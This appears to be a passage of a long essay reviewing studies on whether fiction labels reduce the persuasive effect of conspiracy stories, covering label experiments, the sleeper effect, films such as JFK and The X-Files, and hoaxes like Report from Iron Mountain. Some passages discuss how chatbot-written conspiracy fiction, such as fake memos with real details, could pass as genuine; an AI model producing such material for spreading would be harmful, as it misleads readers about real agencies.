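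Comparisons like these are less reliable than they look, because excluding people after the experiment undoes the random assignment. Suppose a student finds the fiction version so convincing that she later reports it as true. The analysis excludes her because she got the label wrong. Excluding readers like her removes some of the most persuaded people from the fiction group, which makes the label look more protective than it was.

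#### Results across many studies

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, did this for studies of whether stories persuade people. They express the effects as correlations (r), where 0 means that reading the story had no relation to people's answers and 1 would be a perfect relation:

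| Outcome | Studies | Participants | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 37 | 7,376 | .17 |
| Attitudes | 40 | 7,132 | .19 |
| Intentions | 28 | 5,211 | .17 |
| Behaviour | 5 | 978 | .23 |

For two groups of equal size, a correlation of .17 corresponds to a d of about 0.35. The effect of "Murder at the Mall" in Appel and Maleckar's experiment was roughly three times as large, so the story is unusually persuasive, or at least targets beliefs that are easy to change. Its results may not apply to an average story, let alone one written by a chatbot.

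Braddock and Dillard found "mixed results" on whether fiction persuades less than non-fiction. Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because the fiction and non-fiction studies used different stories on different subjects, so a gap between them could have many causes besides the label. The size of the effect did not depend on whether people read, heard or watched the story. A 2025 meta-analysis focuses on film, television and radio drama.

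#### No detectable difference does not mean no difference

Most of these experiments were too small to reliably detect a modest difference in persuasiveness between fact and fiction. They therefore don't establish that the two are equally persuasive, though researchers sometimes summarise the work that way.

Appel and Maleckar's experiment leaves open a wide range of possible effects of a fiction label. The 40 readers of the fiction version scored 0.15 points higher than the 36 readers of the non-fiction version. The group sizes and the spread of the answers give a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, from 0.59 points higher for fiction to 0.29 points lower. Since the non-fiction version raised belief by 0.89 points, these results fit a label that removed a third of the story's effect, but also one that made the story considerably more persuasive.

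Green and Brock's fourth experiment was larger, with 84 and 81 readers, but its story had a smaller effect (d = 0.4). If the fiction label cut that effect in half, to 0.2, an experiment of this size would detect the reduction only about a quarter of the time. The four experiments together had about 250 readers for each of the two main labels, which would raise the chance to around 60%, so their agreement makes a large protective effect unlikely.

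Researchers would need more than 500 readers for each label to have an 80% chance of detecting a label that halves an average story's effect (from 0.35 to about 0.17), and all of these experiments had far fewer.

The evidence that a fiction label doesn't fully prevent persuasion is much stronger. In Appel and Maleckar's experiment, the answers of people who read the fiction version differed from the control group's by more than one standard deviation. If the label had prevented persuasion, the two groups would have answered alike. It is still unclear whether the label makes a story slightly less persuasive.

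### Two weeks later

In all the label experiments so far, people answered questions straight after reading the text, so the results can't show whether a story gains influence as readers forget the label.

The psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues first described this sleeper effect after the Second World War. They had tested soldiers' opinions either five days or nine weeks after they watched a film, and found that the film had changed opinions more after nine weeks. Later researchers often failed to repeat the result. Meta-analyses eventually suggested that the effect does occur, but only if the message is persuasive on its own, the reason for discounting it is strong enough to suppress its influence at first, and people forget that reason faster than they forget the message.

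#### A story with false facts

Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, tested this for fiction. They translated the kidnapping story that Gerrig and Prentice had used, moved it to Heidelberg and added a love story to make it read more like literature. Its characters make 16 claims about the real world, eight true and eight false. A second version made the true claims false and the false ones true. Of 81 participants in Cologne, 58 read one of the two versions and 23 read part of an unrelated novel.

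Half of the participants rated their agreement with the claims the same day, and the other half did so about two weeks later. Using different people for the two sessions meant that nobody's later answers could reflect a memory of their earlier ones. The researchers then compared the readers' ratings with those of the control group, on a 9-point scale where a negative number means less agreement with the truth:

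| Claims in the story | Same day | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.00 | +0.15 |
| False | −0.34 | −0.61 |

The false claims had nearly twice as much influence after two weeks. Appel and Richter conclude that fiction produces an absolute sleeper effect, meaning its influence grows over time rather than just fading more slowly than that of other messages.

The result is less certain than this suggests. Each session had only 29 readers. The significant result was for the gap in agreement between true and false claims, which widened from 0.34 to 0.76, partly because agreement with the true claims rose. For the false claims alone, the change was 0.27 points, and chance could easily produce a change of that size, according to a rough calculation from the published standard errors. The researchers also predicted that the false claims would make people less sure of their answers at first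 and that this effect would wear off. The averages moved that way, but the change over time was not significant.

The experiment also didn't test the effect of the fiction label, because everyone read the story as fiction. It therefore can't show whether the story's influence would have grown less without a label to forget. Appel and Richter acknowledge they can't be sure that readers' knowledge that the story was fiction limited its influence at first.

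#### Television

Jakob Jensen and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2011 with a fictional television programme that contained false information. Morris and Evans (2014), in *Our House of Cards?*, report that viewers in that study were more likely to hold beliefs matching the programme two weeks later than immediately after watching it. Absorption in the programme did not predict this, but identifying with a character did. Jensen and colleagues counted their study as the second to find a delayed effect of fiction, and thought there was still not enough evidence to settle the matter.

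Morris and Evans then tried it with political fiction. They showed students at two American universities the first episode of *House of Cards*, a series about a congressman who lies and manipulates his way to power. A control group watched an episode of *The Office*, a comedy. All 87 students were then reminded, aloud and in writing, that what they had seen was fiction. Some viewers of *House of Cards* answered questions about politics straight away, and the others did so two weeks later. Four of the answers, on a scale from 1 to 7, are the most informative:

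| Statement | *House of Cards*, same day | *House of Cards*, two weeks later | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective politicians must be ruthless | 4.59 | 3.90 | 2.90 |
| Effective politicians must be manipulative | 4.68 | 3.47 | 2.75 |
| Effective politicians must spend a lot of time scheming | 4.26 | 3.53 | 2.90 |
| Politics is too complicated for someone like me | 4.29 | 5.07 | 3.38 |

On the same day, the episode had a large effect on all three beliefs about politicians, despite the reminder. This part of the experiment is the most relevant to conspiracy fiction, because "politicians must scheme to succeed" is much closer to a conspiracy theory than a false claim about seat belts is. The three beliefs then weakened, which is the reverse of a sleeper effect.

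After two weeks, the viewers still scored 0.6 to 1.0 points higher on these beliefs than the control group, about 40% to 60% of the original difference. With about 30 viewers and 21 people in the control group, the experiment couldn't distinguish a remaining effect of that size from chance. The results therefore don't establish Morris and Evans's claim that these beliefs returned to the control group's level.

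Only the last statement showed a delayed rise, and that rise has another likely cause. The US government shut down on 1 October 2013 because of a budget dispute. The control group answered on or before that day, while the delayed group answered between 7 and 15 October, during the shutdown. News about the deadlock could have made politics seem harder to follow. The episode had no significant effect on two other questions about whether ordinary people can influence the government, or on whether students planned to vote or campaign.

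#### How firm the sleeper effect is

*Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) provides the widest evidence on persistence. This meta-analysis covers 14 studies that measured effects both immediately and after a delay of one day to six months. Stories were slightly more persuasive than factual messages such as brochures. Their advantage was d = 0.14 at first and 0.16 later, and the change was not significant. For beliefs, as opposed to attitudes and intentions, stories had no significant advantage at either time. The advantage of fictional stories also stayed almost the same (0.07 at first, 0.08 later).

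This doesn't rule out a sleeper effect, because Oschatz and Marker compared stories with other messages. If the effects of both faded or grew by the same amount, the gap between them would stay the same. Nearly all the studies were also about health, where the story's message is usually true and readers have no reason to discount it.

The sleeper effect for fiction is therefore plausible but not established. Two experiments found that a story's influence grew over two weeks, but one of them, Appel and Richter's, was small. The *House of Cards* experiment mostly found that influence declined. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that some of a story's influence lasts at least two weeks.

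The label experiments give a further reason to doubt that a fiction label produces a sleeper effect. The effect requires a label that makes the story less persuasive at first, so that the story can become more persuasive once readers forget the label. Green and Brock did not detect any such initial reduction from a fiction label, and neither did Appel and Maleckar. The hoax label did make the story less persuasive, so it is more likely to produce a sleeper effect. Someone who reads that the FEMA camps are a known hoax might doubt them at first but take them more seriously a month later, when the camps still seem familiar but the warning doesn't come to mind. None of these experiments tested the hoax label after a delay.

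Appel and Richter suggest testing whether forgetting is the cause by reminding some readers, just before the delayed questions, that the claims came from a work of fiction. If the influence had grown because people forgot the source, the reminder should cancel the growth. People who reopen the chat in which they asked for the story get this kind of reminder from their own request at the top, but people who reread a copy that has lost its label do not.

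## Conspiracy plots on screen: JFK, Wag the Dog and The X-Files

None of the stories in the label experiments contained a conspiracy theory. Three other studies used films or television that did, with conflicting results. People who watched *JFK* or *Wag the Dog* believed more in the kind of plot they had just seen, but viewers of an episode of *The X-Files* did not. The plots differ in how believable they are and in how well the characters argue for them. Either difference might explain the conflict, but no known experiment has tested this by changing only the plausibility or only the arguments of a single conspiracy story.

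### JFK

Oliver Stone's *JFK* (1991) follows Jim Garrison, the New Orleans district attorney who prosecuted a local businessman, Clay Shaw, for plotting to kill President Kennedy. The jury acquitted Shaw, but in the film Garrison is the hero and the conspiracy is real.

In *The Psychological Impact of Viewing the Film "JFK"* (1995), Lisa Butler, Cheryl Koopman and Philip Zimbardo surveyed 53 people on their way into the cinema and 54 on their way out. Those leaving believed more strongly in the conspiracies the film depicts, but their wider political judgements were no different. They were also angrier and less hopeful, according to a passage from the study quoted in Robins and Post (1997). Adkins and Castle, in *Moving Pictures?* (2013), add that viewers were much less inclined to vote or donate to a political campaign.

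Nobody assigned people to the two groups at random, so the film may not be the only difference between them. If the groups came from different showings, for example, an afternoon audience could have been older or more suspicious of the government than an evening one. People who disliked the film may have left early or walked past the researchers, while those it impressed stopped to fill in the questionnaire. The people leaving had not answered any questions before the film, so there is no way to check whether they already believed in the conspiracy.

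Both groups had chosen to see the film, so interest in the subject can't by itself explain the gap between them. But the result is weaker evidence about people who would never have gone to see it. Robins and Post think political films mostly strengthen beliefs that viewers already hold, and most Americans already suspected a conspiracy in Kennedy's death.

The lack of change in wider political judgements is also weak evidence. With groups of this size, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 0.55 standard deviations, which is well above the average effect of a story. *JFK* could have made viewers somewhat more cynical about politics in general without the survey detecting it.

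#### A weak fictional frame

We would learn little about fictional framing from even a perfect experiment with *JFK*, because the film hardly has a fictional frame. Robins and Post class it as a docudrama, which dramatises real events with real people as characters, unlike *Gone with the Wind*, which puts invented characters into a real historical period. Stone mixes newsreel of the assassination with invented scenes, which blurs the boundary between the two. He also implicates eight groups, including the CIA, the Dallas police and the Mafia. Robins and Post think this mass of material leaves even unconvinced viewers feeling that "there has to be something to it".

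Nera and colleagues point out that Stone presented *JFK* as the product of rigorous journalistic inquiry. Viewers who came out believing in the plot were therefore accepting what the director told them rather than ignoring a warning that it was fiction.

A chatbot could write the FEMA story in the same style, mixing real officials, dates and quotations from documents with invented ones. A "fiction" label would be accurate, but it wouldn't show readers which parts were invented.

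### Wag the Dog

*Wag the Dog* (1997) is much more obviously invented. In this comedy, a president's advisers hire a Hollywood producer to distract voters from a sex scandal by faking a war with Albania. Mulligan and Habel (2013) showed the film to one group of participants in an experiment reported in *The Implications of Fictional Media for Political Beliefs*. That group was more likely than other participants to believe that the US government has fabricated a war for political gain and will do so again. Mulligan and Habel call the film "outlandish" and the belief "far-fetched".

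Of the three studies, this one provides the best evidence that conspiracy fiction can persuade people who have every reason to know it is fiction. The film had an effect even though it is absurd and hardly anyone could mistake it for a documentary.

However, the belief that changed was broader than the plot. Viewers only had to think that an American government would fake a war and had done so at some point, not that anyone had faked one with Albania. Green and Appel noted that readers adopt general assertions of this kind more readily than details of a story's world. Similarly, viewers of *House of Cards* came away with a darker view of politicians in general.

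The belief also has some basis in history. In 1964, the Johnson administration asked Congress for authority to use force in Vietnam, citing two attacks on American ships, the second of which almost certainly never happened. This falls far short of inventing a whole war, but a film about a fake war could remind viewers of real deceptions like this one, which might explain part of the increase in belief.

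For the FEMA story, the equivalent belief would be that a government agency might secretly build camps. The *Wag the Dog* result suggests that a story could increase that suspicion even if everyone knew it was invented. It is weaker evidence that readers would believe FEMA has built camps, because that is an accusation against a named agency.

### The X-Files

*The X-Files* is an American series about FBI agents Fox Mulder, who believes in aliens and cover-ups, and Dana Scully, who is sceptical. Nera and colleagues chose a 44-minute episode in which the two discover that a global elite is using alien technology to take over the United States. The plot also includes murdered witnesses, mass surveillance and controlled news media. The researchers wanted a mainstream programme that presented a whole conspiratorial worldview, because people who believe one conspiracy theory tend to believe others.

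In their first study, they recruited 81 people in Belgium through Facebook and told them that the research was about enjoyment of popular series. The last digit of each person's phone number determined whether they answered questions about conspiracies before or after watching. The researchers dropped three people who got a check question wrong, which left 41 who answered before the episode and 37 who answered after it. Agreement is on a scale from 1 to 7:

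| Statement | Before the episode | After the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Laws limiting privacy are tools of the elite to enslave the population | 4.27 | 3.62 |
| Some groups secretly have extremely advanced military technology | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Western governments will break the law, and even kill, to protect secrets | about 5.3 | about 5.2 |
| Average of the three | 4.83 | 4.35 |

The researchers expected the episode to increase agreement, but people who watched it agreed less. None of the differences was statistically significant. The two groups also had similar scores for conspiracy mentality.

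A drop like this could be a *boomerang effect*, in which people who feel pressed to accept a view move away from it. To test this, Nera and colleagues ran a second study in Britain. They recruited 216 people and excluded 50 for wrong answers to check questions, leaving 166. These participants read a summary of the episode and watched only its last eight minutes. The researchers also replaced the questionnaire's statement about privacy laws with one closer to the plot, that organisations above governments secretly create worldwide chaos for profit.

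This time the two groups gave almost the same answers, so the study found neither persuasion nor a boomerang effect. Few viewers felt that the researchers were trying to manipulate them.

Nera and colleagues then pooled the two studies in a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival hypotheses predict the results. The results favoured no effect over an effect in either direction by about 4.5 to 1, and over an increase in belief by 20 to 1.

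#### The size of effect the studies could have missed

If the two groups in the second study were about the same size, the chances of detecting a true effect on a standard test were roughly these:

| True effect (standard deviations) | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 90% |
| 0.35 (average for a story's effect on beliefs) | 33% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 14% | 25% |

Neither study could reliably detect an average-sized effect, and both would probably have missed a small one. Their results still limit how large any increase in belief is likely to be. In the first study, the 95% confidence interval for the three beliefs runs from about 1.03 points lower after the episode to 0.07 points higher. In the second, an increase of up to about 0.35 standard deviations would still fit the data. Pooling the two studies lowers that limit to about 0.15. An average-sized increase is therefore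 unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

The 20-to-1 figure looks more decisive than this because of how the test defines "an increase in belief". In its usual form, the test gives half its weight to increases of more than 0.7 standard deviations, twice the average for a story. This weighting counts against the hypothesis of an increase whenever the real effect is small or absent. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the two studies favour no effect over a true effect of 0.35 standard deviations by hundreds to one, but over a true effect of 0.1 by only two or three to one.

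The pooled limit also depends heavily on the drop in the first study, which may have been chance. Adornetti argues that, because the researchers measured each person's beliefs only once, the people who answered before the episode may have been more conspiratorial to begin with. She adds that the groups may have differed in how analytically they think, which also affects belief in conspiracy theories. If the groups started out unequal, that difference could have hidden a real increase in the first study, and the second study alone can't rule out an average effect.

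Adornetti's objection applies even more strongly to *JFK*. Assignment by phone digits is at least unrelated to people's politics, whereas nothing made the two cinema groups comparable. The design used by Nera and colleagues can detect persuasion, though. They based it on a Spanish experiment with *Camino*, a film critical of the Catholic organisation Opus Dei. People who answered after that film had a more negative view of Opus Dei than people who answered before it.

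Another limitation of the second study is that it couldn't test whether the video made people more suspicious in general. All of its participants answered the conspiracy mentality questions after watching the video, including the group that had answered the other questions beforehand. The only evidence on general suspicion comes from the first study, which had 78 people.

### Other films and dramas

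The *X-Files* result is unusual for a screen drama. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined 77 experiments on films, television and radio dramas, with 24,380 participants in 12 countries. On average, the dramas moved audiences' beliefs towards their message by 0.316 standard deviations, compared with people who saw nothing or something unrelated. Attitudes moved by 0.276, intentions by 0.299 and behaviour by 0.21.

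The effects were about as large after a delay as immediately afterwards. They were smaller in field experiments, where people encounter a drama in more ordinary circumstances, than in laboratory and online experiments. The studies of conspiracy plots were mostly done online or in controlled settings, so they may overstate the effect of watching a thriller at home.

Rahmani and colleagues also compared dramas that governments, charities or researchers made to change people's minds with dramas made mainly to entertain, and found no significant difference. Apparently, a drama can persuade people even if its writer didn't intend it to. If the same is true of written stories, asking users whether they want a conspiracy story for fun or for propaganda may reveal how they plan to use it, but not how persuasive it will be.

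These results may not extend to false accusations. Of the 63 experiments that compared a drama with either no message or an unrelated one, 28 measured health outcomes and 22 measured stigma against groups such as migrants or people with HIV. Few of the dramas made false claims. A viewer who learns from a soap opera that HIV tests are quick and private can confirm it with a doctor and will hear the same message elsewhere, but a viewer who hears from a television character that an elite controls the weather will mostly hear the opposite elsewhere. The average effect of 0.316 is therefore an estimate for stories whose message is true or at least respectable, and conspiracy fiction may well have a smaller effect.

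#### Issues that people have already argued about

Adkins and Castle's own experiment, which had the features that the *JFK* study lacked, suggests when a film is most likely to change opinions. They randomly assigned 268 American students to one of three films and questioned them two weeks before the screening, straight after it and two weeks later. One film was *The Rainmaker* (1997), in which an insurance company refuses to pay for a young man's leukaemia treatment. The control group watched a comedy-drama about a rock band.

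At the time, Americans were arguing fiercely about President Obama's health care law. Adkins and Castle expected *The Rainmaker* to have little effect on questions that had already been debated at length, and more effect on those that had received less attention. On a 5-point scale, support for "government-run healthcare", the most debated idea, rose by only 0.11 among viewers of the film, about the same as in the control group. Support for a new agency to oversee insurers, the least debated, rose by 0.43 and was still 0.27 above its starting point two weeks later. In the control group, it did not rise at all.

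These are opinions about policy, and beliefs about secret camps may not follow the same pattern. If they do, stories will be most persuasive about conspiracy theories readers have never come across. Most people have already decided what they think about aliens and secret world governments. Far fewer have a view on a rumour about rail yards owned by FEMA, and a chatbot can invent an accusation nobody has heard before.

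### A newer test

In 2023, Adornetti knew of no study besides the *X-Files* one that had applied theories of narrative persuasion to belief in conspiracy theories. The closest recent data come from *Leave the world(view) behind, but keep the words* (Miani, Adornetti and colleagues, 2026), in which Italian students watched *Leave the World Behind*, a thriller about a mysterious collapse of American society. Of the 285 students in the first study, 161 answered questions about conspiracy mentality before the film and 124 answered them after it. The two groups' scores were almost identical, and a change of more than about 0.24 standard deviations in either direction would be hard to reconcile with the data. A second study of 100 students, using a different questionnaire, also found no significant difference.

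This study had a larger sample than either *X-Files* study but was a less direct test. The film never settles whether a conspiracy caused the collapse. Miani and colleagues chose it because they were studying how people interpret an ambiguous story and weren't trying to persuade anyone. They also measured general suspicion, which tends to be stable, rather than belief in anything specific to the plot. Their result makes it less likely that a single ambiguous thriller turns viewers into conspiracy theorists, but a film that names the culprits could still make people believe that accusation.

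### Why the X-Files episode may have failed to persuade

Nera and colleagues offer several explanations for their result. If one is right, it would help predict which conspiracy stories are persuasive.

#### Aliens

The aliens may have made the plot too implausible. *JFK* has nothing supernatural in it, and its central event really happened. Miani and colleagues draw the same contrast and cite research in which conspiratorial material about another real event, the Chernobyl nuclear disaster, did change beliefs.

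The ratings from the second *X-Files* study only partly support this. Viewers judged three elements of the plot on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Element of the plot | Could happen in real life | Based on fact |
|---|---|---|
| The US government assassinates people who know state secrets | 5.64 | 4.63 |
| The US government hides and uses alien technology | 4.33 | 3.3 |
| A secret organisation plans to take over the US and the world | 4.09 | 3.3 |

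Viewers found the aliens no less plausible than the secret organisation, so a version without aliens might have been no more persuasive. They also found the assassinations quite believable, yet the episode did not significantly increase the belief that governments kill to protect secrets. If plausibility were all that mattered, that belief should have risen. It may have had little room to rise because most people agreed with it before watching, or an implausible plot may discredit even its more believable parts.

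People who found the episode more plausible believed more in the conspiracies it depicts, which Nera and colleagues take as partial support for their explanation. But this correlation would appear even if the episode persuaded nobody, because people who already believe that governments assassinate witnesses will find such a scene realistic. A better test would be whether the episode changed beliefs more among viewers who found it plausible than among those who didn't, but the paper does not report that test.

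*Wag the Dog* also shows that a ridiculous story can persuade. Its events are absurd, but they involve only things people can do, such as filming in a studio and lying to reporters. Persuasion may depend on whether viewers can imagine the plot working in the real world, even if they laugh at it.

#### Arguments

Another possibility is that the episode states its theory without giving viewers much reason to believe it. Green and Brock's theory of transportation implies that weak arguments should do almost as well as strong ones, because absorbed viewers hardly weigh them. But Nera and colleagues cite more recent work by Schreiner and others, in which stories with strong arguments were more persuasive than stories with weak ones, especially among people who were sceptical at first, as most people are when they first hear a conspiracy theory.

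Conspiracy theories can persuade people when argued for outside a story. Van Prooijen, Ligthart and colleagues (2021), in *The entertainment value of conspiracy theories*, gave 300 people in Britain an article about the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris. One version argued that someone had started the fire deliberately and that the public did not know the truth. The other, with the same length and structure, supported the official account that the fire was an accident. Belief in a conspiracy averaged 2.84 on a 5-point scale after the first version and 1.72 after the second (d = 1.1). *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that a chatbot can also persuade people in conversation.

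The Notre-Dame effect is about three times the average for a story, but the comparison with *The X-Files* isn't fair. The article appeared to be non-fiction and was about a recent event that few readers had firm views on. The official version may also have lowered belief in the comparison group, which would make the gap look larger. Any of these differences could matter as much as the arguments. Nera and colleagues did not compare versions of the episode with stronger and weaker arguments, so their explanation remains a guess.

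Van Prooijen and colleagues mainly studied the role of entertainment. Readers found the conspiracy version of the article more entertaining, and this accounted for roughly a sixth of the difference in belief. In another experiment, they described an election event in either vivid, emotional language or detached language, and people who read the vivid account suspected a conspiracy more. Users who ask for a story normally get vivid, emotional language, so a fictional frame could make the text more persuasive even as it reminds readers that the text is invented.

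#### Stigma

Nera and colleagues also suggest that people resist conspiracy theories because others look down on those who believe them. Films have changed attitudes to the death penalty and to Opus Dei, which are divisive subjects, but neither side of those debates is widely ridiculed. The *X-Files* episode might even have reminded viewers of the stigma, since its plot is stereotypically conspiratorial and Mulder and Scully get help from the host of a web show called "The Truth Squad".

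Stigma is the least convincing of the three explanations. In both studies, the average participant agreed slightly with the conspiratorial statements, which is not what we would expect from people ashamed to admit such beliefs. Participants also answered the questionnaires online, with nobody watching. Stigma could still explain part of the contrast with *JFK*, because believing in a conspiracy to kill Kennedy has always been too common in America to be embarrassing.

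A chatbot user can avoid all three obstacles by asking for a story with no aliens, a detailed case supported by real events and a narrator who seems too sensible to be a conspiracy theorist. The retired FEMA engineer is already such a narrator. If Nera and colleagues are right about why the episode failed, their result is not a good reason to expect such a story to fail too.

### Viewers who already believe in conspiracies

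In both *X-Files* studies, people with a stronger conspiracy mentality enjoyed the episode more. In the second study, these viewers also thought it more likely that the events could happen in real life and found that the story made more sense. These two judgements statistically accounted for the whole link between conspiracy mentality and enjoyment. Whether viewers thought the episode was based on facts made no significant additional difference.

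A fiction label mainly addresses the last of these. Viewers learn from it that the events did not happen, but not whether they could. A viewer can fully accept the label and still enjoy the episode as a realistic picture of how governments behave.

The same viewers raised fewer silent objections as they watched. In the first study, they also paid closer attention and thought more about the issues in the episode. Those who identified with Mulder, the believer, had a stronger conspiracy mentality (4.53 on average) than those who identified with Scully, the sceptic (3.86), although everyone saw both characters. Including a sceptic for balance may therefore do little for readers who are already inclined to believe in conspiracies.

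Viewers with a conspiratorial outlook do not always find a conspiracy in an ambiguous story. Miani and colleagues asked their students to write an essay interpreting *Leave the World Behind*, then had Anthropic's AI model Claude rate how conspiratorial each essay was. Students with a more conspiratorial outlook did not write significantly more conspiratorial essays, though they did use more words such as "deception" and "government". They may have been writing for course credit rather than to convince anyone, or the film may have given them too little material for a conspiracy theory. The *X-Files* episode presented a complete conspiracy, as a chatbot does when a user asks for one.

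The difference between believers and other viewers matters because people outside the laboratory choose what they watch. In experiments, researchers choose the film and show it to participants, most of whom might never have picked it themselves. The usual audience for conspiracy fiction probably includes more people who already find such plots realistic, and someone who asks a chatbot to write a conspiracy story has made a more deliberate choice than someone who picks a programme from a list. Nera and colleagues suggest that this kind of fiction could strengthen believers' views over time by giving them more material that fits what they already think. They recommend following viewers of conspiracy series for much longer, because a questionnaire after one episode can't detect a change that takes years.

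## Report from Iron Mountain: a satire later taken as fact

In the label experiments, a researcher gave each person a text with its label attached. Outside the laboratory, people get texts as photocopies, reprints and reposts, and whoever makes the copy decides whether to keep the label. *Report from Iron Mountain* (1967) is an American satire written as a leaked government study. Its author admitted in 1972 that he had made it up, but two decades later far-right publishers were selling it as genuine.

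The case is an imperfect test of a fiction label, because the first edition didn't have one. The satirists passed the report off as real for more than four years, so its history mainly shows what happens when a text is labeled as fiction late.

### A joke that had to look real

According to The New Yorker's *A Lefty Reunion* (1996), the idea came from a 1966 news item that blamed a stock market dip on a "peace scare". The staff of *Monocle*, a left-wing humour magazine edited by Victor Navasky, imagined a government study that finds peace too dangerous to allow. Navasky asked Leonard Lewin to write it. E. L. Doctorow, then editor-in-chief of the Dial Press and later a well-known novelist, agreed to publish it.

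Lewin signed only the introduction. U.S. News & World Report's *Hoax or Horror?* (1967) summarises his cover story, in which a professor called "John Doe" gave him the manuscript. Doe supposedly belonged to a "Special Study Group" of 15 experts who had met in secret between 1963 and 1966. The group finds that societies need war to stay stable. It considers substitutes, including a made-up threat from space and a new form of slavery, and decides that war must continue until something better is available.

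The satirists worked hard to keep the report plausible. Doctorow presented the book to Dial's sales staff as serious non-fiction. When people asked Lewin where it came from, he said he was only permitted to tell them that "it is what it is". The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who was in on the secret, vouched for it in a *Washington Post* review under a false name.

Many readers suspected a joke anyway. Doctorow recalled that most reviews mentioned the possibility of a hoax. The Spectator (1968) praised the style as perfect parody, then added, "At least, one hopes that it is parody". In 1967, Kirkus's reviewer could not decide whether the book was a joke, according to Kirkus Reviews' notice of a later edition, *Report from Iron Mountain*.

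The government was also unsure whether the report was real, according to the British journalist Phil Tinline, who published a history of the hoax, *Ghosts of Iron Mountain*, in 2025. In his essay for The New World, *Donald Trump and the power of hoaxes*, he writes that White House officials hedged when a journalist asked about the report, and the story reached the front page of the *New York Times*. Officials investigated for days before concluding that it was fake, and even then some privately told reporters that it might be real. Besides the book, believers could cite a respectable news magazine, U.S. News & World Report, which quoted an unnamed source as confirming that a Kennedy official had set up the group, and that President Johnson "hit the roof" and had the report suppressed.

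### The admission, the reprints and the lawsuit

In March 1972, Lewin admitted in the *New York Times Book Review* that he had written the report. He defended the deception by saying that nobody would have discussed the report's serious points without "its ambiguous authenticity". A clear label would have spoiled his satire, and people who ask a chatbot for convincing conspiracy fiction may feel that a disclaimer would spoil theirs.

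Lewin had admitted in a major American newspaper in 1972 that the book was satire, but copies kept circulating among people who had never heard of the admission, even after the book went out of print in 1980. In Reason's *The Conspiracy Jokers* (2025), a reviewer of Tinline's book recalls getting a spiral-bound photocopy from a friend in 1988, at 18. The friend said it was a secret government report that had vanished from shops, almost as though someone had suppressed it. With no internet to search, the reviewer read it but couldn't tell whether it was "a genuinely monstrous document or a very dry joke".

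Around the same time, the American militia movement rediscovered the report and began citing it as proof of a government plot against individual liberty. In the early 1990s Willis Carto, an admirer of Hitler who ran a network of far-right organisations, had it reprinted without asking Lewin. Carto's side argued that the report was a government document, which under American law would mean it had no copyright.

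Lewin sued for copyright infringement, and the two sides settled in 1994. They kept the full terms secret, but Lewin received more than a thousand of the unauthorised copies. He got control of his book back, and in 1996 a mainstream publisher reissued it openly as satire. Because the case was settled, no court ruled on whether the report was genuine.

### Why the admission did not persuade believers

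Navasky told The New Yorker that the more Lewin denied the report was real, the more conspiracy theorists thought he was part of the cover-up. The publisher of the *Patriot Report*, a pro-militia newsletter, insisted in 1995 that Report from Iron Mountain was "an official document done by the will of the President".

This reasoning is more coherent than it looks. An admission of authorship is evidence of a hoax only if it is likelier to happen when the report is a hoax than when it is genuine:

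odds of genuine after the admission = odds before × (chance of an admission if genuine ÷ chance of an admission if a hoax)

Suppose a reader thinks a hoaxer has an 80% chance of eventually confessing, and a genuine secret report has only a 5% chance of being falsely claimed as a hoax by someone who says they wrote it. A confession then divides the odds that the report is genuine by 16. Another reader, who accepts the report's premise of a ruthless government, may think officials would have an 80% chance of arranging a false confession. For this reader, the confession leaves the odds unchanged if a hoaxer also had an 80% chance of confessing, and doubles the odds that the report is genuine if a hoaxer had only a 40% chance.

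In Appel and Maleckar's experiment, a hoax label weakened a story's effect on readers, who had no reason to distrust the researchers supplying the label. Such a label may give no protection to readers who distrust its source.

### What made the report easy to pass on as real

The report is written as a study, and its footnotes cite real sources, so checking a few of them makes the report look more trustworthy. The setting is real too. Iron Mountain was a storage facility in New York's Hudson Valley, and the Kennedy administration did commission studies.

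A page of *Report from Iron Mountain* looks like a page from a think tank report. Apart from the cover story about "John Doe", the book has no characters or scenes to show that it is invented, as most pages of the FEMA story would have.

Finally, the report's premise explains its lack of support, as in the FEMA story. A government that had suppressed the study would deny that it existed. A denial would be harder to dismiss if the report were about bridge repairs, because people don't expect officials to lie about commissioning such a report.

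A chatbot can produce both kinds of fiction. Someone who asks for the FEMA story gets dialogue, but a user can also ask for the secret memo that the engineer found in a filing cabinet. That request is also for fiction, but it produces a document that could pass for real without any editing.

### Circulation, belief and influence

*Report from Iron Mountain* was a bestseller and appeared in 15 languages. Its circulation doesn't show how many people believed it, because many buyers probably bought it as a joke or a puzzle. The evidence of belief comes mainly from individuals' statements. Some of these are hard to interpret, because Carto's organisation needed the report to be genuine to reprint it for free. Nobody appears to have surveyed readers, so the share who believed it is unknown.

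*Ghosts of Iron Mountain* (2025), Publishers Weekly's review of Tinline's book, names Oliver Stone, the Oklahoma City bomber Timothy McVeigh and QAnon among those the report influenced. Tinline thinks the report influenced Stone's *JFK*, so an invented document may have helped shape a film that changed beliefs. The report also inspired a second hoax, which the broadcaster Alex Jones and QAnon's anonymous "Q" have treated as real.

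Tinline told CJR, an American journalism magazine, that the report supplied supposed evidence for several conspiratorial worldviews. But he added that people with such views "hunt around for food wherever they can find it", and might have found something else. The militia movement already distrusted the government. The report could have given its members more confidence, or something to show recruits, without causing their distrust.

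### The Protocols of the Elders of Zion

*The Protocols of the Elders of Zion* is an antisemitic forgery that a Russian newspaper first printed in 1903. It purports to record Jewish leaders planning to take over the world. Much of it also began as satire, but somebody rewrote the satire to make a different accusation.

In 1864 the French lawyer Maurice Joly attacked the emperor Napoleon III in *The Dialogue in Hell Between Machiavelli and Montesquieu*. Joly's Machiavelli explains how a modern despot can control the press and strip institutions of their power. The book does not mention Jews. Whoever forged the *Protocols* took passages from it, mostly from Machiavelli's lines, and turned them into the words of Jewish plotters. The historian Norman Cohn counted more than 160 borrowed passages, which make up about two-fifths of the *Protocols* and nearly all of one chapter.

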